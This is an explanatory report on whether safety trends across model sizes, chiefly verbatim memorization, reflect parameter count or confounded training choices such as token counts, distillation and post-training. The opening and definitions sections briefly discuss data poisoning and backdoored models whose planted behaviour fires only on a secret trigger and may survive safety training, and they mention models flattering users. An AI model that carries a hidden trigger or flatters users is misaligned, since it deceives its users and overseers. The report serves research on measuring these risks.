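# Whether Safety Trends Across Model Sizes Reflect Parameter Count or Differences in Training

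## What changes when one model is larger than another

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Its predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. A model's size is its number of parameters (N). Developers usually release models of several sizes together under one name, as a model family. To study how a property changes with size, researchers tend to test each member of a family and plot the results against N.

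Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 family ranges from a model with 2.6 billion parameters, which Google calls the 2B, to one with 27 billion. If several common claims about safety and size are right, the 27B model should repeat more of its training text word for word than the 2B. It should also flatter users more and refuse dangerous requests more reliably. If someone plants harmful examples in the training data, the 27B should pick up the behaviour faster. If the planted behaviour appears only in response to a secret trigger, it should survive more of the training meant to remove it in the 27B than in the 2B.

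Differences between Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 27B could have little to do with parameter count. According to the family's technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024), Google trained the 27B model on 13 trillion tokens and the 2B model on 2 trillion. The 27B model learned from the text alone, while the 2B model learned from a larger model's predictions about the text. A researcher who finds a difference between them could therefore attribute it to the tenfold gap in size, the 6.5-fold gap in training data, or the training method.

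### How a model learns, and what can go wrong

Training begins with pretraining. The developer splits a very large body of text, the corpus, into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next tokens more probable. The training tokens (D) are all the tokens processed this way, counting repeats, and D divided by N is the number of tokens per parameter. Developers call a ratio of about 20 compute-optimal because it gives the best performance for a fixed amount of computation.

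A pretrained model continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates sample answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader is often another model trained on people's preferences, so this stage is a plausible source of both flattery and refusal.

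Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually larger, model (the teacher). In the version that *Gemma 2* describes, the student minimizes

−Σ P_T(x | c) · log P_S(x | c)

where c is the preceding text, x runs over every possible next token, P_T is the teacher's probability for x and P_S is the student's. Put a 1 in place of P_T for the token that really came next, and a 0 for all the others, and this becomes the formula for ordinary pretraining. The difference is that a distilled model gets the teacher's whole spread of guesses at every step.

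Memorized text here means extractable text, which is training text that a model completes word for word when given the words before it. Google tests for it by giving a model 50 tokens from the corpus and checking whether the next 50 match. Data poisoning means placing examples in the training data that teach an unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, it is called a backdoor. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), a study of backdoors and distillation, used copies of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with planted backdoors that fired at least 99% of the time with the trigger and at most 0.5% of the time without it, so testing without the trigger would rarely reveal them.

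A confounder is something that differs along with size and also affects the result. Google trained the 2B model on 512 chips and the 27B on 6,144, but the number of chips probably isn't a confounder for memorization, because there is little reason to think it changes what a model memorizes. There is more reason to think that the number of times a model was trained on a passage affects memorization, so that number would be a confounder if it also differed with size.

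### What differs inside real families

Models in the same family can differ in more than size, although the word "family" suggests otherwise. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 models from five families, describes members of a family as typically sharing features such as their pretraining method, while varying in size and in whether they have had instruction tuning. Developers' own reports show how often members of a family don't share these features. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) documents Meta's first Llama models, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) covers a family from Alibaba. In *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026) describe three small models that they added to Apertus 8B, an openly documented model from 2025.

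| Family | Training tokens by size | Data mixture | Distillation in pretraining | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 6.7B and 13B: 1.0 trillion; 32.5B and 65.2B: 1.4 trillion | Same proportions at every size | None | None (base models) |
| Gemma 2 | 2B: 2 trillion; 9B: 8 trillion; 27B: 13 trillion | One description for all sizes, without proportions | 2B and 9B only | One recipe for all sizes |
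| Qwen3 | All sizes: about 36 trillion | Same dataset at every size | None reported | 32B and 235B: four stages; 0.6B to 14B, and 30B: distillation from the 32B or 235B |
| Apertus | 8B: 15 trillion; 0.5B, 1.5B and 4B: 1.7 trillion | 8B: all phases; the others: final phase only | 0.5B, 1.5B and 4B, from the 8B | Same fine-tuning recipe; simplified preference training for the three small models |

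Llama 1 is the simplest of the four model families. Its two larger models were trained on 40% more text than the two smaller ones, in the same proportions, and at half the learning rate (the setting for how far each step moves the weights). Tokens per parameter fall from about 149 for the smallest model to about 21 for the largest. Because these all change along with parameter count, a trend across the four sizes can't by itself show which of them is responsible.

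In Gemma 2, the training method differs between sizes, as does the amount of training. Google trained the 27B from scratch and, as its *Gemma explained* confirms, used it as the teacher for the 2B and the 9B. Tokens per parameter rise and then fall with size, at roughly 765 for the 2B, 866 for the 9B and 477 for the 27B. Post-training followed the same recipe for all three. Google first used supervised fine-tuning on answers that mostly came from a larger teacher, with further distillation on text the student itself produced. It then applied reinforcement learning against a reward model about ten times the size of the model being trained, and finally averaged the weights from several runs. If that factor of ten held at every size, each size also had a different reward model.

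Distillation can improve a model's predictions as much as a large increase in parameter count. *Gemma 2* reports two experiments that compare distillation with training from scratch. In the first, a 2B model trained on 500 billion tokens averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks from scratch and 67.7 with a 7B teacher. The second measured perplexity, or how badly a model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better). Models of 200 million, 400 million and 1 billion parameters reached 23, 19 and 17 from scratch, and 21, 17 and 15 with distillation. The distilled 400-million model therefore matched the from-scratch model with two and a half times its parameters, and comparing only those two would wrongly suggest that size has no effect on prediction. Neither experiment measured a safety property, and distillation may affect memorization or backdoors quite differently, but the size of the effect is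 a good reason not to ignore it.

In Qwen3, by contrast, the main differences in training come after pretraining. Pretraining was about as uniform across sizes as in any commercial family, although the team set the learning rate and batch size separately for each model. The 32B and 235B models were then trained on long worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Next they learned to switch between a slow reasoning mode and a quick one, and then had a second round of reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, with human preferences among the rewards. The six smaller models did not go through these stages directly. They were trained to imitate a teacher model's answers, and then to match the teacher's token probabilities on answers they generated themselves. A plot of flattery or refusal across the Qwen3 chat models therefore covers two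 training methods, and among the dense models the method changes at the largest size, 32B.

Nearly everything about the Apertus models differs by size. The three small models were trained only on data from the last phase of the 8B's training, which had the strictest quality filtering. A document removed by that filtering could still have been in the 8B's earlier training data, but it could have influenced the small models only through their teacher's predictions.

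Training also differs across sizes in other 2026 model families. For *Ministral 3* (2026), the French company Mistral cut a 24B model down to 14B, trained it on the parent's predictions, cut the result down to 8B, and did the same again to get to 3B. D is hard to define for the 3B model because its weights derive from three larger models. NVIDIA gave both models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) a trillion tokens of distillation, but with different teachers and loss functions. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) listed a token count for each size, from 2 trillion for the 1B to 14 trillion for the 27B. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives no token counts and mentions audio data for only three of its five sizes.

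Developers usually disclose how much pretraining data they used, but rarely what it consisted of. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 releases from 17 families. Of these, 37 disclosed the amount of pretraining data, but only three disclosed its composition by domain. None of those three was among the 27 releases that offered weights without substantial access to the training data and code. The audit also gave a group of models credit when the documents covered just one of its sizes, so disclosure for individual sizes is probably less complete than these counts suggest.

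### Why developers train the sizes differently

Developers train models of different sizes differently because they want the best model they can get at each size, and a comparison that isolates the effect of size is of little use to their customers.

Larger models justify more training data. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 65B model needs 1.3 trillion tokens, nearly the whole corpus Meta had assembled, and a 7B model needs about 140 billion. Developers train small models far past that ratio because they are cheaper to run, and the running costs continue for as long as people use the model. Touvron and colleagues found that their 7B model was still improving after a trillion tokens, but the gains shrink. By the time of *Gemma 2*, the latest small models needed up to 15 trillion tokens to improve on the state of the art by a percent or two, and Google turned to distillation to get more out of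 each token.

Distillation also takes relatively little computation once the large model exists. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* says that distilling a small model takes a tenth of the GPU hours that the four-stage process would. Panferov and colleagues produced all three of their small models with less than 12% of the computation used to pretrain the 8B, including the computation needed to run the 8B over the data and collect its predictions.

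### The candidate causes

Seven things besides parameter count could produce a trend across the sizes of a family.

- Corpus contents: a model cannot recite a document that it never saw. This can happen even with one shared mixture. By the proportions that Touvron and colleagues give, the two smaller Llama models would have got through only about four fifths of the Common Crawl web text, while the two larger ones read all of it.
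- Corpus size, meaning the amount of distinct text. If the copies of a passage stay fixed while the corpus around them grows, the passage makes up a smaller share of what the model learns from. This is dilution, and it applies to poisoned examples as much as to ordinary ones.
- Repetition. The larger Llama models went through Wikipedia 2.45 times. The same proportions imply about 1.75 times for the smaller ones, so part of any extra recall of Wikipedia could come from the extra reading.
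- Fine-tuning settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps. Equal settings may not amount to equal treatment: Mistral found its 3B base model more sensitive to these choices than the 8B and the 14B.
- Pretraining length, which counts every token processed and can differ relative to size even when the text is identical. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes five Romanian-language models that all read the same 131 billion tokens, and the smallest still got 791 tokens per parameter against 22 for the largest.
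- Post-training. Sometimes a developer changes the recipe because a small model breaks under the standard one. Ordinary fine-tuning made Mistral's 3B reasoning model repeat itself endlessly, so the company added a distillation step from another teacher for that size alone.
- Measurement. Google scored the 2B, 9B and 27B chat models of Gemma 2 on two toxicity benchmarks. Average toxicity went up slightly with size on RealToxicity (8.16, 8.25, 8.84) and down on ToxiGen (48.32, 39.30, 38.42). The models were the same in both cases, so here the direction of the trend depends on the choice of test.

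## Four ways to hold training equal while size varies

Suppose a researcher trains two models from scratch with the same corpus, data mixture and post-training recipe. The smaller model has 1 billion parameters and is trained on 20 billion tokens. The larger has 10 billion parameters, and the researcher must choose how many tokens to train it on. With 20 billion, both models would be trained on the same text. With 200 billion, they would have the same number of tokens per parameter. With 2 billion, the two training runs would use the same amount of computation, and with about 6 billion, the models would be equally good at predicting text. Any of these could reasonably count as "the same training", and the choice can determine whether a safety problem seems to grow with size, shrink or stay the same.

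### The slope along each path

Let y be the result of some safety test, such as the share of certain passages that a model recites. A simple way to write how it depends on size and training length is

y = c + b_N · log N + b_D · log D

where c is a constant and the logarithms are to base 10. Then b_N is the change in y when N grows tenfold and D stays the same, and b_D is the change when D grows tenfold and N stays the same. If D changes along with N, the slope of y against log N becomes

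b_N + b_D · s

where s is the slope of log D against log N. Each way of holding training equal amounts to a choice of s.

- Fixed tokens: D doesn't change, so s = 0 and the slope is b_N.
- Fixed tokens per parameter: D = kN for some constant k, so log D = log k + log N. That makes s = 1 and the slope b_N + b_D.
- Fixed compute: a training run takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so log D = log(C/6) − log N. That makes s = −1 and the slope b_N − b_D.
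- Fixed loss: the loss is a model's average prediction error on text, which pretraining reduces. A larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so s is negative. Its value depends on the starting point, and near the compute-optimal ratio it is about −1.

Suppose the slopes are b_N = +0.10 and b_D = −0.10, which are invented values. A model ten times larger then recites 10 percentage points more of the passages, while ten times as much training text dilutes them and lowers the share by 10 points. The size effect is +0.10 at fixed tokens, 0 at fixed tokens per parameter, +0.20 at fixed compute and about +0.20 at fixed loss. Two groups could therefore correctly report either that size makes memorization worse or that it makes no difference, depending on what they held fixed.

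Trends in real measurements can also reverse depending on what is held equal. Developers often compress a finished model by storing its weights at lower precision (quantization), which makes its predictions somewhat worse. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) measured this damage in more than 1,500 compressed checkpoints, mainly from Pythia, a controlled suite of models. The damage grew in proportion to D^0.5251 / N^0.2261, where D is the number of training tokens and N is the number of parameters. By that formula, a tenfold increase in size reduces the damage by about 41% at fixed tokens and by 82% at fixed compute, but doubles it at fixed tokens per parameter. The exponent on D may also reflect the learning rate. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) attributes most of the apparent effect of data to the learning rate, because damage jumps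 when the rate falls towards the end of training, regardless of how much text the model has been trained on.

In another case, nearly all of an apparent size effect came from data. The critical batch size is roughly the amount of text per training step beyond which adding more stops saving time efficiently. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, measured it in models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. When training tokens grew in proportion to the parameter count N, the critical batch size grew as N^0.47, nearly tripling for each tenfold increase in size. With the number of tokens fixed, it grew only as N^0.087, or about 22% per tenfold increase. When they held the model at 302 million parameters and varied only the tokens, it rose much as it had when both grew together.

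A suite that trains every size at one tokens-per-parameter ratio can reveal only the sum b_N + b_D. Slopes of +0.10 and −0.10 would fit its results as well as two slopes of zero. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for formulas that predict loss. Of 24 published study designs, 13 failed the paper's test for reliably separating the contributions of N and D, three of them because they used a single ratio.

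### Loss and the compute-optimal point

To find s along the fixed-loss path, one needs a formula for the loss. The usual one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little training. For the loss to stay constant, a fall in one penalty has to cancel a rise in the other:

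(αA/N^α) · d log N + (βB/D^β) · d log D = 0

So s = −r, where r = (αA/N^α) / (βB/D^β), and the slope of y at fixed loss is b_N − r·b_D. The ratio r is roughly the loss reduction from 1% more parameters divided by the loss reduction from 1% more tokens. If r is 4, a model with 1% more parameters can reach the same loss with about 4% fewer tokens.

At fixed compute, 1% more parameters always means about 1% fewer tokens. This trade lowers the loss when r is above 1 and raises it when r is below 1, so the loss is lowest at r = 1, the compute-optimal point. Since s is −1 there on both paths, the fixed-loss curve and the fixed-compute line touch without crossing.

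Hoffmann and colleagues also found this minimum directly, by training models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets. The best N and the best D both grew roughly as the square root of compute, so their ratio stayed roughly constant. They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. In a plot of those two models against size alone, capability would appear to fall as models grow.

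The published coefficients were wrong, although the main conclusion was right. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 data points from one of the original figures and found that the fitting procedure had stopped too early. The published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, not the 20 used for Chinchilla. The corrected fit (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43, β = 0.3658) implies about 20. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the points again and confirmed the square-root rule, but with an uncertainty range more than forty times as wide as the original.

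The corrected coefficients fill in the example of the two models. The last column uses the invented slopes for recited passages.

| Model and what stays fixed | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute, relative to the 1B | Loss | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, starting point | 20 billion | 20 | 1 | 2.53 | – |
| 10B, fixed tokens | 20 billion | 2 | 10 | 2.33 | +0.10 |
| 10B, fixed tokens per parameter | 200 billion | 20 | 100 | 2.13 | 0 |
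| 10B, fixed compute | 2 billion | 0.2 | 1 | 2.80 | +0.20 |
| 10B, fixed loss | 6 billion | 0.6 | 3 | 2.53 | +0.15 |

The fixed-loss slope is about +0.20 at the starting point, where r is 0.95, but r falls as the model grows and the number of tokens shrinks, so the figure for the whole tenfold step is +0.15. Over that step, D drops to 30% of its starting value, compared with 10% at fixed compute. The loss of 2.80 is probably too low, because five runs with under 0.4 tokens per parameter, which Besiroglu and colleagues had to exclude, did much worse than the formula predicts.

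Current models are trained far from the point where the two paths touch. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) gives a median of 1,040 tokens per parameter for models with 1 to 10 billion parameters. For a 1B model at that ratio, the corrected formula puts r at about 4. A 10B model would match the 1B model's loss after 38 billion tokens instead of 1.04 trillion, and y would rise by 0.24. The path ends at about 550 million parameters, because no smaller model could reach that loss with any amount of text. These numbers are rough, because the ratio lies outside the range of the original runs, and *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that fits of this kind overestimate the benefit of extra data in very long training runs.

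### Reading a trend across a released family

Few released families follow any of these paths exactly. If a researcher plots y against log N and ignores D, the fitted line has an expected slope of

observed slope = b_N + b_D · δ

where δ is the slope of log D on log N across the same models. *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022) gives its two usual names, Cochran's formula in statistics and the omitted-variable bias formula in econometrics.

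Among the families described earlier, δ is 0 for Qwen3, about 0.18 for Llama 1 and about 0.81 for Gemma 2. With b_N = +0.10 and b_D = −0.10, the observed slopes would be +0.10 for Qwen3, +0.08 for Llama 1 and +0.02 for Gemma 2. Someone comparing the three plots might conclude that Google had nearly solved a problem that Alibaba had not, even though the models differed only in their token counts. If b_D were −0.15, recitation in Gemma 2 would appear to fall slightly with size.

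Every other omitted cause adds a term of the same kind. Distillation is one such cause in Gemma 2, so adding log D to the regression would not be enough. The regression would also have three coefficients to estimate from only three models, leaving no data to check the fit.

Mistral's 3B model was more sensitive to fine-tuning settings than its larger ones, and small models seem to be more sensitive in pretraining too. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained small models with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the choices came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Using a single untuned recipe for every size is therefore more likely to hold back the smallest models, which could create or exaggerate a size trend.

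### Is loss a confounder or a mediator?

The number of training tokens (D) is a confounder because developers choose it alongside the parameter count (N), and both affect the result. Adjusting for it removes a distortion. Loss is different because adding parameters lowers it. If larger models recite more text because they predict text better, then loss is a mediator, a step through which size affects recitation, and adjusting for it removes part of the effect that the researcher wanted to measure.

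Suppose y depends only on the loss and rises by 0.5 for each unit that the loss falls. In the table, going from 1B to 10B at fixed tokens lowers the loss by 0.20, so y rises by 0.10. At fixed loss, y doesn't change. A researcher who compared only models with equal loss would conclude that size had no effect, even though it caused the entire increase at fixed tokens.

A fixed-loss comparison doesn't isolate the remaining effect of parameters either, because the larger model is also trained on fewer tokens. In the example with b_D = −0.10, about half of the +0.20 slope comes from the cut in tokens.

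Models with equal loss can still behave differently, which limits what a comparison at equal loss can show. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models on three kinds of artificial text, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss, and compared models that had nearly reached it. Although the models had almost the same loss, simple classifiers trained on the larger models' internal representations did better by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points on the three kinds of text. Their explanation is that training drifts towards "flat" solutions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and that a larger network contains flatter ones.

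In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) came to nearly the opposite conclusion for ordinary language models. They followed models of 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters through 2.5 trillion to 3 trillion tokens of training and tested them on 12 tasks. The results for all three sizes fell on the same curve when plotted against loss. So did the results for 28 smaller models, each trained from scratch on between 33 billion and 500 billion tokens. All these models shared a corpus, a tokenizer and an architecture. Du and colleagues replied to Liu and colleagues that the earlier theory applies only near the minimum loss, which large language models are far from reaching. They added that they had tested their own models with prompts, without fine-tuning.

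Later work has mostly supported Du and colleagues when the training data stays the same. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints and found that the relation between pretraining loss and loss on test tasks shifted substantially with the pretraining data, but little or not at all with model size. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reported that better text prediction doesn't always bring better task results, and that the relation can change with the corpus or the task. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) again found a single curve across model sizes and several ways of stretching limited data.

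The evidence that models with equal pretraining loss are comparable is much weaker once fine-tuning begins. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training. A model with a pretraining loss of 2.71 did noticeably better after fine-tuning than one with a loss of 2.61. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) report in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that, after instruction tuning, a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several benchmarks than the same model stopped at 2.3 trillion. Refusal, flattery and resistance to safety training all depend on what happens during or after fine-tuning, so equal pretraining loss is a poor guarantee that two models are comparable in those respects.

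Matching models on loss doesn't guarantee that they have memorized the same amount, because loss is an average over the whole corpus and two models with the same average can differ on any given passage. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) compared models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at several fixed compute budgets. The best model for factual questions was larger than the one with the lowest overall loss, while the best model for code was smaller and trained on more tokens. So near the compute-optimal point, a modest shift towards more parameters and fewer tokens improves factual recall and worsens code but barely changes overall loss. The researchers suggest that facts are harder to compress than code and take up more capacity. If so, larger models might also recite more training text than smaller ones with the same loss, though the researchers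 didn't test that.

### Choosing a comparison

A developer deciding how to spend a training budget needs the size effect at fixed compute. If usable text is the tighter limit, comparing at fixed tokens is better. The compute needed to run the model also grows with N. Suppose users will put as many tokens through the model as it saw in training, at the usual estimate of 2N operations per token. Holding the total compute for training and use fixed makes s about −4/3, and the example slope becomes +0.23. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that drawing many answers per question also favours smaller models with longer training.

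A forecaster wants to predict the next generation of models, which will probably have both more parameters and more data. Fixed tokens per parameter is a natural first guess, but a forecaster who expects D to grow more slowly than N should use the value of s that matches that expectation. Extrapolation also adds error. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula's predictions get worse as the compute gap between the fitted runs and the predicted ones widens.

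The fixed-tokens comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of extra parameters, because both models can be trained on exactly the same text. Also comparing the models at fixed loss helps show whether better prediction accounts for the difference. In a poisoning experiment, fixing D lets the experimenter hold both the number of poisoned documents and their share of the corpus constant. If D grows with N, the experimenter has to choose one.

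## Verbatim memorization across released model families

The best-known claim about size and safety, that larger language models memorize more of their training text, rests mainly on one experiment. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters and found that the amount of training text that could be extracted rose steadily with size. These models are small by current standards, but recent papers still cite the result as established.

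### The 2022 experiment

Carlini and colleagues used the test for extractable text described earlier, varying the prompt length but keeping the continuation at 50 tokens (about 25 words). The model generated its most probable token at every step (greedy decoding), so each test had a yes-or-no result.

The four models came from the GPT-Neo family and were trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public corpus. Testing all of it would have taken more than 30 years on a single GPU, and a small random sample would have contained very few heavily repeated passages. The researchers therefore grouped passages by length, from 50 to 500 tokens, and by how many times they occur in the corpus. They drew 1,000 passages from each group, for a total of about 500,000. Across this sample, the share of passages that a model completed rose by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. A straight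 line against the logarithm of parameter count fitted the four results with an R² of 99.8%.

The figure of 19 points depends heavily on the sample, which contains far more duplicated text than the Pile as a whole. In a plain random sample of 1,000-token passages, the 125M model completed 4% and the 6B model 7%, a rise of less than 2 points per tenfold increase in parameters. Completion rates also rose with prompt length. The 6B model completed 33% of the duplicate-heavy sample with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450.

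A better predictor might also complete passages it had never seen. To check this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to OpenAI's GPT-2 models, which were trained on a different web corpus. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for the similarly sized GPT-Neo 1.3B, and larger GPT-2 models did hardly better than smaller ones. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Most of GPT-Neo's 40% is therefore memorization, although the baseline may be a little low because GPT-2 is much worse at predicting the Pile in general, at 1.05 bits per byte against 0.75 for GPT-Neo 1.3B.

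### Did the four models have the same training?

The GPT-2 comparison separates memorization from good prediction, but it can't show whether parameter count caused the rise among the four GPT-Neo models. Showing that requires the models' training to be similar enough. EleutherAI, the research group that trained them, published model cards, which are short pages describing how each model was trained. The cards for *GPT-Neo 125M*, *GPT-Neo 1.3B*, *GPT-Neo 2.7B* and the 6B model list different training lengths. The last column below comes from Carlini and colleagues' count of the sequences each model memorized.

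| Model | Training tokens | Training steps | Tokens per step | Sequences memorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 300 billion | 572,300 | 0.52 million | 4,812 |
| 1.3B | 380 billion | 362,000 | 1.05 million | 10,391 |
| 2.7B | 420 billion | 400,000 | 1.05 million | 12,148 |
| 6B (GPT-J) | 402 billion | 383,500 | 1.05 million | 14,792 |

The 6B model is GPT-J, which came from a separate project and has its own training code and a somewhat different architecture. Carlini and colleagues excluded a fifth model, with 20 billion parameters, because its training setup and tokenizer were different. GPT-J uses the smaller models' tokenizer, but its training setup also differed from theirs.

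Because all four models used the same corpus, longer training meant repeating text. According to the card for *Pythia-70M*, a later EleutherAI model with another tokenizer, 300 billion tokens is just under one pass through the Pile. By this rough estimate, the 125M model was trained for about one pass and the 2.7B model for about 1.4. The repetition probably increased memorization, so b_D is likely to be positive here, unlike in the earlier example, where new text diluted the old.

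The differences in training length can't have contributed much, though. Across the four models, the slope of log D on log N (the δ of the previous section) is about 0.085. Even if training on ten times as much text added 50 points to the extraction rate, these differences would account for only about 4 of the 19 points.

GPT-J's separate origin is harder to adjust for. From 125M to 2.7B, the count of memorized sequences rises at a steady rate of about 5,500 per tenfold increase in size. From 2.7B to GPT-J the rate is about 7,500, although GPT-J had slightly fewer training tokens. GPT-J's different recipe could explain the faster rise, or the true curve could bend upwards. The overall slope doesn't depend much on GPT-J, since dropping it lowers the slope from about 5,800 to 5,500.

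A straight line through the four counts in the table has an R² of 99.5%, even though the last step between counts is over a third steeper than the others. With only four points, an R² near 100% is weak evidence that the relation is linear and no evidence about its cause. Training length also follows log N fairly closely across these models, with an R² of about 90%. The 125M model, which has by far the most influence on the slope, also processed half as many tokens per step as the rest.

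The trend is still unlikely to be an artefact, because the differences in training length are small, the rise is large, and it appears among the three GPT-Neo models even when GPT-J is excluded. But the figure of 19 points per tenfold increase comes from four particular models and a deliberately unusual sample, so it would be a mistake to apply it to language models in general.

### The same question in other families

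Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis on other models. Extraction again rose with model size wherever they could compare several sizes, but the amount of extracted text varied widely between families.

The most striking case is Meta's OPT family. The researchers tested sizes from 125 million to 66 billion parameters and found nearly the same upward trend as in GPT-Neo, but at rates orders of magnitude lower. OPT-66B memorized a smaller fraction of the Pile than GPT-Neo 125M did, despite having over 500 times as many parameters. Meta's training corpus overlapped with the Pile, but it left out some of the Pile's text, included many new sources and had been deduplicated (stripped of repeated text).

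Carlini and colleagues suggested that careful data curation and training might reduce memorization, or that even a slight shift in the data might change which passages a model memorizes. They couldn't choose between these explanations without OPT's original training data. That data would have let them limit the test to passages OPT had trained on and count how many copies of each had survived deduplication.

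Google's T5 models were trained to fill in missing pieces of text from a web corpus called C4. Extraction again rose with model size across the range from 77 million to 11 billion parameters. But among sequences repeated 100 times, the 3B model memorized only 3.5%, compared with 53.6% for GPT-Neo 2.7B. The training objective may not account for the whole fifteenfold gap, because the corpus and the test also differed. T5 had to correctly restore a random 15% of a passage's tokens, while GPT-Neo had to continue a passage for 50 tokens.

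Repetition had a less regular effect in T5 than in GPT-Neo. Sequences that occurred 138 to 158 times were memorized more often than those that occurred 159 to 196 times, because the first group consisted mainly of whitespace, which is easy to predict. Duplication counts can therefore also mislead, unless the compared passages are about equally hard to predict.

The clearest evidence about data comes from three 1.5-billion-parameter models that Lee, Ippolito and colleagues trained for *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021). One used the original C4, one a version without near-duplicate documents, and one a version without repeated 50-token strings. Lee and colleagues found that both kinds of deduplication reduced memorization. Carlini and colleagues later tested the models on sequences with fewer than 35 copies in the original corpus. The model trained without repeated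 strings memorized 1.2% of these sequences, compared with 3.6% for the model trained on the original.

That is a threefold reduction with no change in parameter count. In the GPT-Neo table, the 6B model, which has 48 times the parameters of the 125M model, memorized about three times as many sequences. The corpora and samples differ, so the match is partly a coincidence, but it suggests how much a single decision about data can matter. Deduplication stopped helping for sequences with more than about 100 copies. The researchers suspected that it had missed some duplicates, because any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes must be imperfect.

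Within a model family, larger models usually memorize more than smaller ones, but how much the family memorizes overall depends largely on its corpus and training objective. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much text a model will reproduce verbatim.

### Extraction from later models

Work from 2025 and 2026 supports this division but adds some complications. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They calculated the probability that a model would produce the exact next 50 tokens from roughly every tenth character of each book. Smaller models generally memorized less. But results differed widely between two Meta models of almost the same size, both trained on the first Harry Potter book. Passages that the model would produce with at least 1% probability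 covered 91% of the book for Llama 3.1 70B and 25% for Llama 1 65B.

Differences between developers were just as wide. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 49% of *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1 70B (counting extraction probabilities as low as 0.1%), 5.8% from Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% from DeepSeek V1 67B. The last two may not have been trained on the whole book. The size trend also does not hold for some individual works. At a probability of at least 50%, 0.26% of the novel *Sandman Slim* was extractable from Pythia 12B, but only 0.12% from Llama 3.1 70B. These amounts are tiny, but they show that a trend in averages need not hold for the particular book in a copyright case.

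*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) allowed up to five edits and found more extraction from larger Llama 2 models, across 7B, 13B and 70B. A size trend measured only by exact matching could in principle come from the strictness of the test, because exact matching might miss text that a model reproduces with small changes. The amount extracted again depended on the book, with *The Great Gatsby* much more extractable than *Orlando*, which even the 70B model had barely memorized.

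*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found that memorization rates rise nearly log-linearly with model size within families, including Pythia and OLMo, but differ greatly between families. The newer OLMo 3 had a lower rate than OLMo 2 at the same sizes, which the paper attributes to its larger corpus, but the two generations memorized a similar number of sequences. A claim that one generation is "safer" can therefore depend on whether memorization is measured as a rate or a total.

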